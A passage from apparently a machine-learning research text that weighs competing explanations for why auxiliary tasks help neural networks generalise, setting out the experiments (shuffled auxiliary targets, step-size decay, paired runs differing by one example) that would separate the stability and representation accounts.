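| fewer poor solutions | lower | unchanged | unchanged | no clear prediction |
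| more useful features | no clear prediction | smaller | unchanged | smaller |

The third column separates the two explanations that involve the gap from the two that do not. Shuffled targets then help to distinguish the stability account from the representation account. The earlier stability proofs for shared linear models do not use the auxiliary labels, so on the stability account, shuffling them should leave the gap just as small. On the representation account, the advantage should disappear, because there is no reason to expect features that predict shuffled targets to suit the end task. The distance between parameters also helps to distinguish the two, since the stability proofs for SGD rely on the parameters staying close, while networks with equally useful features can have very different weights.

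Lowering the step size towards the end of training would distinguish between the first two explanations for a lower training loss. In Milanesio and colleagues' theory, the error due to noise is proportional to the step size, so if the auxiliary task helps by reducing this error, its advantage should shrink as the step size falls. If it has helped the network escape a poor solution, the advantage would remain.

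Even a large experiment could not establish uniform stability, because twin runs test only a few of the possible replacements. The largest change observed is therefore a lower limit on the worst case. For a small network with clipped gradients, the interval method of *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* would give an upper limit for the dataset used. Comparing the two limits would show how much of the bound reflects real sensitivity and how much comes from slack in the proof.

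The existing evidence is mixed. Jarrett and van der Schaar's results varied less between random splits, which suggests greater stability, while the higher training accuracy in Le and colleagues' vowel experiments suggests easier optimisation. Neither study trained pairs of models on datasets that differed in a single example.
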